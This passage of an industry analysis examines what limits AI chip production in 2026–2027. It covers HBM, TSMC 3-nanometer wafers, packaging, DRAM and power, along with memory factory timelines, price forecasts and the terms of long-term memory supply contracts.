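The four designers' total spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of this spending grew from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The widest uncertainty ranges for these two shares, 42–62% and 54–73%, overlap, but the ranges that allow only for uncertainty in the cost of HBM, 48–56% and 60–67%, do not, so the rise is probably real.

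A component can limit output without being the most expensive. Packaging became the main limit in 2024, when it made up only about 18% of spending.

### From DRAM wafers to HBM stacks

The number of HBM stacks that memory makers can finish depends on how many good dies each DRAM wafer yields and how many stacks survive assembly:

HBM stacks = wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

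For example, suppose each wafer yields 400 good dies, and adding a die to a stack succeeds 99% of the time. A 12-die stack then survives with a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 89%. A thousand wafers make about 29,500 good stacks, enough for 3,700 chips with eight stacks each. With 8-die stacks, the yield is 92% and the same wafers are enough for about 5,800 chips. That is 56% more chips, slightly better than the 50% that the number of dies alone would suggest. (The 400 dies and the 99% are illustrative.)

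Each stack also needs a base die, which connects the memory to the processor. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies with its 4-nanometer process, an advanced process for logic chips. They took up an estimated 50–60% of that process's capacity in August (Wang, 2026, *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4*). So making more HBM4 also requires more logic wafers, although Samsung makes these in its own factories and doesn't use TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity.

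#### Why HBM needs more silicon

HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DDR5 to store the same amount of data. Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, gave this figure for HBM3E at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 and said the gap was growing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) also puts the ratio at about three, rising to nearly four with HBM4.

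HBM uses the extra area to move data faster. A memory die is divided into sections called banks, which can work at the same time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32. HBM also needs space for wider data paths, power delivery and the vertical connections between dies. One HBM3E die delivers 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die.

Chip designers can't easily get around the shortage by putting DDR5 next to the processor. For dies of equal capacity, HBM delivers roughly ten times as much bandwidth per wafer as DDR5. The space along the processor's edge is also limited. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated in March 2026 that the edge space for one HBM4 stack, which carries about 2.5 terabytes a second, would carry at most 128 gigabytes a second with DDR5. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he argues that most of the processor's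 arithmetic capacity would then go unused.

#### What ordinary DRAM loses

Samsung executive Kim Taewoo told Reuters that HBM takes about 20% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity and will take nearly 30% in 2027 (卜, 2026, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*).

If total capacity stayed the same, ordinary DRAM would fall from 80 of every 100 wafers to 70, a loss of 12.5%. The ten wafers moved to HBM would produce only a third as much memory. Total wafer capacity would have to grow by about 14% to keep ordinary DRAM output steady, unless newer processes fit more data on each wafer. Samsung's percentages already measure wafers, so 卜's article counts the extra silicon twice when it suggests that the loss could be two or three times the change in HBM's share.

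Higher HBM prices don't automatically persuade memory makers to switch. If HBM needs three times the wafer area, it has to sell for three times as much per gigabit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, before the extra cost of stacking. Counterpoint put ordinary DRAM at about $2 per gigabit in late October 2026, which would require an HBM price of $6. TrendForce forecasts an average of only $3.70 in 2027, up from $1.67 in 2026, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. (Tom's Hardware reported in August that HBM sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5, but that ratio fits DRAM prices from before the shortage.)

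The HBM shortage is partly a matter of price. Chiam and colleagues noted in March that profit margins on DDR had approached or passed those on contracted HBM, and they expected customers would have to pay more for extra HBM in 2027. Li (2026), in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*, similarly says the DDR5 boom gives SK hynix leverage to raise HBM4 prices. TrendForce's November forecast fits both accounts. A buyer who pays enough can probably get more HBM from existing factories, but those factories would then make less ordinary DRAM.

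### HBM or 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI's quarterly data ends in 2025. Forecasts and industry reports for 2026 agree that packaging has become easier to get, but they disagree on whether HBM or TSMC's 3-nanometer process is now the main limit.

#### Packaging

TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, citing TrendForce, projected in July 2026 that CoWoS capacity would reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and that the shortfall would shrink from about 20% to about 10%. Epoch AI uses a lower range of 90,000–110,000 wafers, based on other analysts' figures. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in the third quarter.

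Packaging also has substitutes. Other companies can do some of the work, and Amazon and Google have begun to use Intel's alternative technology to varying degrees. Chiam and colleagues add that TSMC has little reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its processor wafers can fill.

#### The case for 3-nanometer wafers

SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that the supply of 3-nanometer wafers limits the number of AI chips. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to this process at about the same time, and AMD already used it. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI, including CPUs and networking chips for AI servers, would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its lines at more than 100% of planned capacity in the second half of 2026.

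TSMC's capacity reached 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). That is 20–30% more than the monthly average Epoch AI estimates for late 2025, but demand was still higher. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said "We are trying not to become the bottleneck", as quoted in Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). A month later, he said the capacity shortfall was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). Wei speaks for the company selling the capacity, but Chen's supply-chain sources also described a shortage in September.

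In 2026, AI chip designers could still take wafers from phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that TSMC could make processors for about 700,000 more Rubin chips if a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometer wafers planned for smartphones went to AI instead. Those chips would also need memory. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Nvidia's figure is 40,000 chips per 100 megawatts, so the extra chips would need about 300,000 DRAM wafers. That is a large amount to find at short notice, since Samsung starts an estimated 180,000 HBM wafers a month.

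#### The case for HBM

Epoch AI expected in May that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would remain the bottleneck through 2027. TechSoda argued in July that the bottleneck had moved from packaging to HBM. Its evidence was that packaging had become easier to get, but chip deliveries weren't getting faster.

Nvidia's move to 8-die stacks is stronger evidence that HBM is the limit, because the move would make little sense if processor dies or packaging were scarcer. But Nvidia may also be responding to the expected rise in HBM prices or to the heat and yield problems of taller stacks.

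The evidence suggests that HBM is the tighter limit for late 2026, at least for Nvidia. SemiAnalysis has a similar view. Chiam and colleagues call memory the next biggest constraint and expect designers who get more processor wafers to quickly run short of memory.

The main limit on AI chip production could shift from memory to processor wafers during 2027. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow 50–60% that year. SemiAnalysis' forecast implies that AI's supply of 3-nanometer wafers will grow by at least 43%, and by more if TSMC's total output increases. If memory per chip stayed the same, the two supplies would support similar growth in chip production. But if every chip used a third less HBM, 50–60% more memory would be enough for 125–140% more chips, and processor wafers would run out first. The switch to shorter HBM stacks will only be partial, since volume shipments aren't due to begin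 until the second quarter. Still, 3-nanometer wafers are a plausible main limit by late 2027, when little of that capacity would be left to take from phone makers.

Designers and suppliers constantly adjust to whichever part is scarce, so several components can be close to their limits at once. The limit also differs between companies. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more wafers, it could get perhaps 5–10% more for 2026, but according to Chen, Amazon's chip unit had recently gained 3-nanometer capacity.

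### Ordinary server DRAM

Ordinary DRAM limits how many servers companies can build around their AI chips. Chiam and colleagues expected demand for it to grow because Nvidia planned to raise the memory on each CPU from 512 to 1,536 gigabytes and many older servers needed replacing. They also expected AI agents and reinforcement learning to require more CPUs for each AI chip.

Prices support this view. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58–63% in the second and 13–18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. By then, they were roughly 3.4–3.8 times their level at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware attributes the third-quarter slowdown to consumer electronics makers being unable to pass further increases on to customers, rather than to better supply.

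Still, ordinary DRAM probably limits the number of AI chips less than HBM does, because system builders can more easily use less DRAM. Nvidia's decision to halve the CPU memory in Vera Rubin modules would leave each CPU with 768 gigabytes, 50% more than in the previous generation.

AI companies can also outbid the makers of phones and personal computers. In March, SemiAnalysis expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by 10–15% in 2026. A 10% fall would free only about 3% of the world's DRAM, and a 25% fall about 7%. Chiam and colleagues compare that 7% to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM, but their comparison counts bits of ordinary DRAM. The same wafers would make only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM, enough for 20–27% of HBM demand. Weak consumer sales therefore help server builders much more than they help companies that need HBM.

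### Electric power

A shortage of electricity can leave finished AI chips unused, though it doesn't limit how many chips factories can make. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a late 2025 podcast interview that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them.

Wei disagreed on an early 2026 earnings call quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Wei recounted asking a cloud company that buys from one of TSMC's customers about power for its data centers. The company replied that it had started working on its power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". The account is secondhand and Wei's company sells the silicon, but TSMC also has reason to check that customers will be able to use what they order.

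Patel also considers chips the harder problem, mainly because a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center can take less than one. Amazon has built some data centers in eight months. These construction times are good evidence that chip supply responds more slowly, but they don't rule out local power shortages. Patel acknowledges that data center delays kept some cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they had promised.

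Rental prices can't settle the disagreement. Patel reported in March that some AI developers were paying as much as $2.40 an hour for an H100, which costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. A shortage of either chips or powered buildings could explain such a high price for a chip that is already installed and running. Growing stocks of finished but uninstalled chips would be better evidence that power had become the main limit.

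## Why memory supply grows slowly

A new memory factory takes about three years to build and bring into production, and longer if the site isn't ready. The factories that could add supply in late 2026 are therefore ones that memory makers chose to build around 2024, soon after a slump in which they lost billions of dollars. Until new factories start producing, extra demand mostly raises prices.

### From a site to finished memory

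A new factory site needs permits and large supplies of electricity and water. For example, SK hynix announced its Yongin project, south of Seoul, in 2019 but didn't start building the first factory there, Y1, until February 2025.

The building shell comes next. Y1 has three stacked levels of production floors (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). By early November 2026, builders had finished the frame of its first phase and about 86% of that phase's construction (이, 2026, *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*). The first cleanroom, a hall with filtered air that keeps dust off the wafers, is due to open in February 2027.

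SK hynix will then install the machines that print and etch circuits, which it has to order well in advance. By July 2026 it had reportedly begun ordering enough equipment for about 20,000 wafers a month (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab*). That is about 7% of the 300,000 a month the company wants to reach at Yongin.

Next, engineers run test wafers and adjust the process until enough of the dies work. This is faster when they copy a process from another factory than when the design is new. Yang Jun-mo, a researcher at South Korea's National NanoFab Center, estimated that the Chinese company CXMT would need at least 18 months to go from samples of a new DRAM design to volume production. He also expected CXMT to struggle to raise the share of working dies above 85%, according to *2040년 HBM 36단·낸드 2000단"…메모리 기술 경쟁 가속* (권, 2026).

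Customers have to approve a memory product before they buy it in volume. For HBM, they test whether the stacks work reliably with their processors, and a failure can force a redesign. In August, TrendForce cited uncertainty about when HBM4E would pass these tests as one reason for chip designers to plan for less memory.

SK hynix expects the first production wafers from its Y1 fab in the fourth quarter of 2027. That is eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens and nearly three years after construction began. The dies then need stacking, testing and packaging, so AI chips that use them probably won't go on sale until 2028.

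Extending an existing plant can be faster. SK hynix decided in April 2024 to make DRAM at M15X, next to its factory in Cheongju, and opened the cleanroom in October 2025. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company expects M15X to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The building took about 18 months, and getting all the tools installed and working is expected to take another 14.

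#### The main projects

| Factory | Start of construction | Expected opening or output |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | 2024 | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
| SK hynix Yongin Y1, phase 1 | February 2025 | First wafers in Q4 2027 |
| SK hynix Yongin Y1, phase 2 | April 2026 | Building complete in June 2028 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | Work resumed in late 2025 | Production from 2028 |
| Samsung's first Yongin factory | Not yet started in late 2025 | Production from 2029 |
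| Micron's first new Idaho factory | Groundbreaking in 2022 | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron Hiroshima, new building | 2026 | Shipments around 2028 |
| Micron New York | January 2026 | Supply from 2030 |

Most of these dates are the sellers' own targets. Micron gave its US dates in December 2025, and the Hiroshima dates come from Japanese press reports a month earlier. Micron has had good reason to speed up since then. Samsung's 2029 target for Yongin is already one or two years earlier than its previous plan, according to a related headline listed with the article *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수"* (황, 2026).

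*SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs* (Lilly, 2026) reports that SK hynix's board approved 54.3 trillion won (about $38 billion) in August 2026 for a second factory in Yongin and one in Cheongju called M17. If construction had started immediately and gone as fast as at Y1, the first wafers would come out in 2029.

#### More from existing factories

Memory makers can increase output sooner by moving existing lines to newer processes, which fit more data on each wafer. According to 董, SK hynix expected its DRAM shipments to rise by around 25% in the fourth quarter of 2026 because of a newer process and its M15X fab. Supply can therefore jump when a project that began years earlier reaches volume production.

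SK hynix says that each new process is harder to introduce and adds less output than the one before. The shift to HBM also offsets part of the gain from any new factory. *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'* (장, 2026) reports a TrendForce estimate that HBM takes 23% of the three memory makers' DRAM wafers in 2026.

HBM also needs special equipment to make the vertical connections through each die. According to Sean, TrendForce expects Samsung and SK hynix to raise their combined capacity for this step from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, a 42% increase. TrendForce expects capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging to grow by 83% over the same period, which is another reason to think packaging won't be the main limit.

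### The effect on prices

When factories can't produce more, prices rise until some buyers give up. Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show DRAM revenue up 369% from a year earlier on about 4% more memory, which implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high.

That may be an overestimate, because TechRadar also describes the 4% as growth "in the quarter", which could mean since the second quarter. SK hynix expects DRAM market volume to grow by around 25% in 2027, about the same as in 2026. If shipments had grown 25% over the year, the average price would have risen to about 3.8 times its earlier level.

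The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose even more, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or 5.5 times as much. The average price for all DRAM reached $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, compared with about $1 for server memory at the peak of the previous boom in 2018.

TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to keep rising throughout 2027, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists its forecast increases as 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would raise prices by 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027.

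#### Why HBM prices may double in 2027

In September 2026, TrendForce forecast that the average HBM price would rise 121% in 2027, from $1.74 to $3.84 per gigabit. By November it had lowered both prices slightly, to $1.67 and $3.70, which makes the rise 122%. HBM4 costs more than older generations, and TrendForce expects its share of shipments to grow from 31% to 51%. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) attributes the forecast rise to tight supply and the shift to HBM4, "rather than uniform price increases".

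TrendForce's own numbers imply that the shift is the smaller part. If HBM4 costs $2.05 in 2026, other HBM must average about $1.50 to give an overall average of $1.67. Raising HBM4's share to 51% at those prices brings the average to only $1.78, an increase of about 7%. (The $2.05 is a minimum, so the true effect could be somewhat larger.)

The shift matters more at 2027 prices because the price gap between generations is wider. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects HBM3E to cost $2.30–2.50. If all HBM other than HBM4 sold for $2.40, the shift would account for about a quarter of the total rise. Either way, most of the increase comes from higher prices for the same generation of memory.

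HBM prices are also rising partly because they are catching up with ordinary DRAM prices. Memory makers set HBM prices once a year, so they couldn't raise them as quickly, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). Nvidia began negotiating 2026 prices in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025).

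Other forecasts were lower. In August 2026, the bank UBS expected a rise of about 79%, and other analysts expected more than 50%, according to Korean press reports relayed by TrendForce. Sellers later did better in negotiations than many had expected. In October, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities estimated that Samsung's HBM4 contracts for 2027 ranged from about $4 to the high $4 range. Some of SK hynix's contracts were reportedly in the low $3 range, but neither company had confirmed a price.

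### Why memory makers hesitate to expand

A memory factory incurs most of its costs before it sells anything. Once the tools are installed, the owner is better off running them than stopping, as long as the price covers wages, materials and electricity. In a glut, prices can therefore stay below the full cost of production for a long time.

Booms tend to cause gluts because makers see the same high prices and start building at about the same time. The new factories then open together, sometimes after demand has weakened. The German company Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009, after a glut and the financial crisis pushed down DRAM prices. Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012, and Micron bought it the following year.

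The surviving memory makers have also had bad years. In 2023, SK hynix had an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won and Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion. Both now make far more than that in a single quarter, so they can take much more risk. But there are only three large suppliers, and each knows that adding too much capacity would lower the price of everything it sells, so caution is profitable even when bankruptcy is unlikely.

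SK hynix plans to shorten the delay by building the shells early and opening the cleanrooms in stages. It will install tools and increase production in line with demand, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The shell takes a long time to build, but the tools cost more. If a finished cleanroom is ready and tools are available, the company could start production in less than a year instead of about three.

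The new buildings at Yongin make a shortage easier to fix, but only if SK hynix buys the tools to fill them. The buildings alone are therefore weak evidence of how much memory they will produce. SK hynix can install tools quickly to meet demand or hold off to keep supply tight. Customers have offered to pay for production lines, which would shift part of the risk to them.

### Inflated orders

Memory makers have to judge demand partly from orders, and orders become less reliable in a shortage. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes one cause, the "rationing game", in which buyers expect a shortage and order more than they need so that they get a larger share.

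Suppose two companies each need 100 units, and a supplier with 150 units divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200 instead, it gets the 100 it needs and the other gets 50. The second company then has good reason to order 200 as well, which brings both back to 75. The supplier now has orders for 400 units, 2.7 times its supply, although the companies need only 200, or 1.3 times its supply.

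The extra orders disappear when supply improves. A companion article, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, describes how this happened with DRAM in the 1980s. Several times, computer companies expected a shortage and placed duplicate orders with several suppliers. They bought from the first supplier that could deliver and canceled the other orders.

Long delivery times can distort orders even without rationing. Lee and colleagues analyze a retailer that treats an increase in sales as a sign of further demand and orders extra to prepare for it. If ρ is the share of a change in sales that carries over to the next period, and L is the delivery time in periods, then:

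variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1))(1 − ρ^(L+2)) ÷ (1 − ρ)

If half of each change in demand carries over to the next period, orders have 1.75 times the variance of sales when delivery is immediate and 2.8 times when it takes three periods. The model assumes the retailer can return unsold stock for free, which memory buyers usually can't do. But it helps explain why demand can look especially strong to a supplier whose products take a long time to arrive.

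SK hynix reported requests for more than twice its supply, but these may be inflated. Customers can also ask Samsung and Micron for the same memory, so adding up all three companies' requests could count some demand more than once. OpenAI's preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK in October 2025 included a demand target equal to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, but no binding order for that amount.

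Prices are better evidence of a shortage than buyers' requests. A buyer who can cancel loses little by requesting too much memory, but buyers have paid several times the old price. SK hynix also requires deposits in its long-term agreements, which makes exaggerating more expensive. Demand therefore very likely exceeds supply, but this evidence doesn't confirm that demand is twice supply.

### When the shortage might end

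Of the three memory makers, SK hynix forecasts the longest shortage, lasting through 2030. Samsung said in July 2026 that the shortage would get worse in 2027 and continue through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). Both companies know their own factory plans better than outsiders do, but they also benefit if customers expect a long shortage, because those customers are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices.

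Independent forecasts are less definite. TrendForce doesn't expect DRAM prices to fall in 2027 but considers 2028 very uncertain. Bruce Bateman, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects supply to improve in 2028–2029 as new factories open, and HBM prices to fall in 2030. His forecast partly supports SK hynix's.

Even short-term forecasts of the memory market have been far off. In May 2026, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised the company's estimate of that year's memory market by 61%, from $552 billion to $889 billion. An earlier TrendForce forecast put 2026 DRAM revenue at $404 billion, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. DRAM makers passed that total within three quarters. Although these forecasts were too low, a forecast for 2030 could just as easily be too high.

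#### The case for a glut

The case for a glut rests on the new capacity due from 2028. TrendForce analyst Ellie Wang said that Samsung plans 200,000 wafers a month in each of the first two phases of its P5 plant, SK hynix wants 300,000 at Yongin, and CXMT plans another 100,000–200,000. These additions total 800,000–900,000 wafers a month.

The three memory makers' current DRAM capacity is around 1.7 million wafers a month, based on a rough calculation from TrendForce's HBM figures, so the new factories would increase it by about half. Omdia expects DRAM demand to grow 19% a year until 2030. If that refers to volume, demand would double between 2026 and 2030. The new factories could meet that demand only if each wafer also produced about a third more memory, which is hard when HBM is taking a larger share.

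If demand grew by 10% a year instead, it would rise by 46% over the four years, and the additional wafers alone would meet it. Any improvement in the manufacturing process would then add to a surplus, as would M17 and Micron's new factories.

SK hynix's plan to delay tools if demand weakens makes a severe glut less likely, but the company can't control what its competitors do. Demand also depends on data centers opening on time. Bateman said shortages of power and water were already delaying some large US projects, and 장 reports concern that the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections could delay plans for 2028 and later.

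## Long-term contracts for memory

Memory makers are trying to reduce the risk of a glut by getting customers to commit to purchases years in advance. By late October 2026, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had reported about 40 such agreements, most for around five years. These contracts give buyers a claim on memory until about 2030, including some from factories that haven't been built yet.

### How memory makers sold before

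Until 2026, memory makers sold most DRAM under short contracts. A phone maker or cloud company would agree on a quantity and renegotiate the price every month or quarter. Smaller buyers, and large ones that ran short, used the spot market, where traders sell memory for immediate delivery at the day's price.

HBM contracts were longer because a chip designer has to plan its product around a particular memory, but they still usually covered only one year. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (December 2025) describe agreements on price and volume for calendar 2026.

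Micron calls its new contracts "strategic customer agreements" to distinguish them from the industry's older "long-term agreements", which bound buyers less tightly. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), the new contracts differ because they contain specific commitments over several years.

Under the old system, buyers soon paid less when the market fell, and memory makers carried most of the risk of building too much. The new contracts move part of that risk to buyers, who get a more secure supply in return.

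### Floors, ceilings and deposits

SK hynix's contracts usually last five years, and their prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. Customers put down deposits or give similar guarantees that they will buy. Micron's contracts have the same basic elements and are also "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes money for the agreed volume even if it doesn't want the memory.

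With a price range, the rule is:

price paid = the market price, but at least the floor and at most the ceiling

Suppose a buyer commits to 100 units. The price starts at $10, with a floor of $8 and a ceiling of $14.

| Market price | Price paid | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $8 | Overpays $300 |
| $10 | $10 | Pays the market price |
| $20 | $14 | Saves $600 |

At a market price of $5, the buyer would save $300 by leaving the contract and buying elsewhere. If the only penalty is losing a $200 deposit, leaving makes it $100 better off. With a $400 deposit, leaving makes it $100 worse off, so it stays. The smaller deposit keeps the buyer in the contract until the market price falls below $6, and the larger one until it falls below $4.

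A deposit gives the seller some of the money up front, which helps even when the contract has a take-or-pay clause. The clause lets the seller demand the full payment in court, but lawsuits are slow, and a bankrupt customer may not be able to pay.

The deposit can shrink over time. If the market price is $5 once the buyer has taken half of its 100 units, the buyer would overpay by only $150 on the remaining 50, so a $200 deposit is enough.

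The seller also has a reason to break the contract when prices are high, and deposits don't restrain it. At a price of $20, the seller gives up $600 by honoring the price ceiling, so it would earn more by delaying deliveries and selling the memory to someone else. The buyer's protection is its legal claim against the seller and the seller's interest in keeping a large customer.

### Micron's agreements

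Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. On its June 24, 2026 earnings call (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026), it said it had signed 16 agreements. Four were with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and the rest with smaller companies in the car industry. The automotive agreements generally last three years, and the other seven typically run until the end of 2030. Together the 16 agreements cover about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND flash volume over the period.

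Fortune (2026) describes the four largest customers as hyperscalers. Micron didn't name them and said only that its large customers include data center companies.

The largest agreements generally set a floor and a ceiling on price. The ceiling is the market price in the second quarter of 2026, which was already very high, and it applies only to existing products. Micron and its customers will negotiate higher prices for new generations later. The ceiling therefore protects buyers of AI chips less, because HBM changes generation every year or two. A customer may have secured its volume for 2029 without knowing what that year's HBM will cost.

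#### What the $100 billion means

Micron expects at least $100 billion in revenue from 14 of the 16 agreements. This is the minimum volume multiplied by the minimum price, so Micron expects to earn much more. S&P Global (2026) describes the $100 billion as the minimum revenue that Micron can enforce under the contracts.

On the call, the UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri pointed out that this is only about $20 billion a year. Micron had just forecast revenue of $50 billion for a single quarter. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, replied that the agreements cover about a quarter of the company's revenue.

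These figures allow a rough estimate of the price floor, which Micron keeps secret. A quarter of Micron's revenue at the forecast pace is $50 billion a year, while the guaranteed minimum is about $22 billion a year over the remaining four and a half years. If the volumes are the same, the average floor is about 44% of the mid-2026 price.

The estimate fits what Micron said about its profits. Its gross margin was about 85%, so production costs were about 15% of the price. If the price fell to 44% of that level and costs stayed the same, the margin would be 66%. Micron said its margin at the floor price would be well above any earlier peak, which the TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar put at about 62%. Since 66% is only slightly above that, the true floor may be somewhat higher than 44%.

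#### Whether the deposits are large enough

Customers have committed $22 billion to Micron, about $18 billion of it in cash. The rest is letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer doesn't. Micron will return the cash mainly in the second half of the contracts, as both sides meet their obligations.

An analyst asked whether Micron could keep a customer's deposit if the customer canceled. Mark Murphy, the chief financial officer, didn't answer directly. He said that the deposits were not advance payments but a separate commitment that reflected a binding agreement. Fortune reported more bluntly that customers who cancel lose their deposits.

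The commitments equal about 22% of the guaranteed minimum revenue. If customers could lose only that amount, they would gain by leaving once market prices fell more than 22% below the floor. By the estimate above, that threshold is about a third of the mid-2026 price.

Memory prices could fall that far, since DDR5 cost less than a fifth as much in October 2025 as in September 2026. If the price returned to its October 2025 level, Micron would have to rely on its legal claims as well as its deposits. The calculation is rough because it treats all customers and products alike, and the deposits and remaining volumes will both shrink.

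A severe fall in memory prices would probably come with a fall in AI spending. Many customers would want to leave their contracts at the same time, and some might be unable to pay. A contract with a rich hyperscaler would then be worth more to a memory maker than one with a company that depends on new investment.

### Samsung and SK hynix

Samsung Electronics (2026) told analysts on July 30 that its long-term memory contracts start with a five-year term, and that each year the two sides can agree to add another year. If they do so every year, the customer always has about five years of supply under contract.

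Samsung requires "substantial" advance payments and had received a quarter of them by July, but said confidentiality agreements prevented it from disclosing the amount. Money Today's *Samsung Electronics Accumulates 168 Trillion Won in Cash…Memory Leads, Foundry Revives* (2026) describes the payments as similar to escrow, money held as security. For mainstream memory, Samsung has also set price floors high enough to protect its investments. It did not mention price ceilings on the call.

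By July, Samsung had signed contracts with what it called the world's five largest data center customers, which it didn't name. Money Today lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among them, and Fortune (2026) suggests that the other two may be Meta and Oracle. Samsung was also close to agreements with five more large customers that needed memory for AI.

By October 29, Samsung had signed ten contracts and was negotiating ten more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. Phone, car and network equipment companies had also begun asking for contracts.

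SK hynix signed up customers at a similar pace. At the end of July, it had long-term agreements with about ten customers, and only some of the contracts included deposits or similar guarantees, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. By late October it had 14 customers, and some were asking for terms longer than five years.

The table shows what each company has said about its own contracts.

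| | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of latest figures | October 29, 2026 | October 28, 2026 | June 24, 2026 |
| Signed | 10 large customers | 14 customers | 16 agreements |
| Coverage | Target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 | More than 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND volume |
| Usual term | Five years, extendable every year | Five years | To the end of 2030; three years for car companies |
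| Price | Floors for mainstream memory | Follows the market within a range | Floor and ceiling in the largest deals |
| Deposits | Required; a quarter received by July | Deposits or similar guarantees | $22 billion, including $18 billion in cash |

The coverage figures from SK hynix and Micron cover contracts they have signed, while Samsung's 60–70% is a goal. In July, Samsung expected to reach that range once it signed the deals it was negotiating. In October, it described the range as a target for 2030 that it was becoming more likely to meet. Han's report that memory makers have locked in "up to 70%" of their capacity therefore matches Samsung's target but exceeds any share the three companies have reported as signed.

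If Samsung reached 65%, while SK hynix stayed at 50% and Micron at 20%, long-term contracts would cover roughly 43% of the world's DRAM, weighting each company by its share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Micron plans to sign more and wants agreements to cover at least half of its revenue. If they covered half of its DRAM, the total would rise to about 49%, and buyers without such contracts would compete for the rest.

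#### The effect on prices

Contracts that cap prices should slow increases for the customers who have them. Samsung's DRAM prices rose about 45% in the second quarter of 2026, less than Chen had forecast in a Morningstar stock analysis. Chen suspects that Samsung was selling more memory under long-term contracts than expected.

The comparison with Micron gives this some support. Micron's DRAM prices rose by a little over 60% in the quarter that ended in May, when few of its new agreements were in effect. But the two quarters don't match exactly, and Samsung also sells a lot of HBM at prices fixed for the year. The contracts are a plausible explanation for the gap, but probably not the only one.

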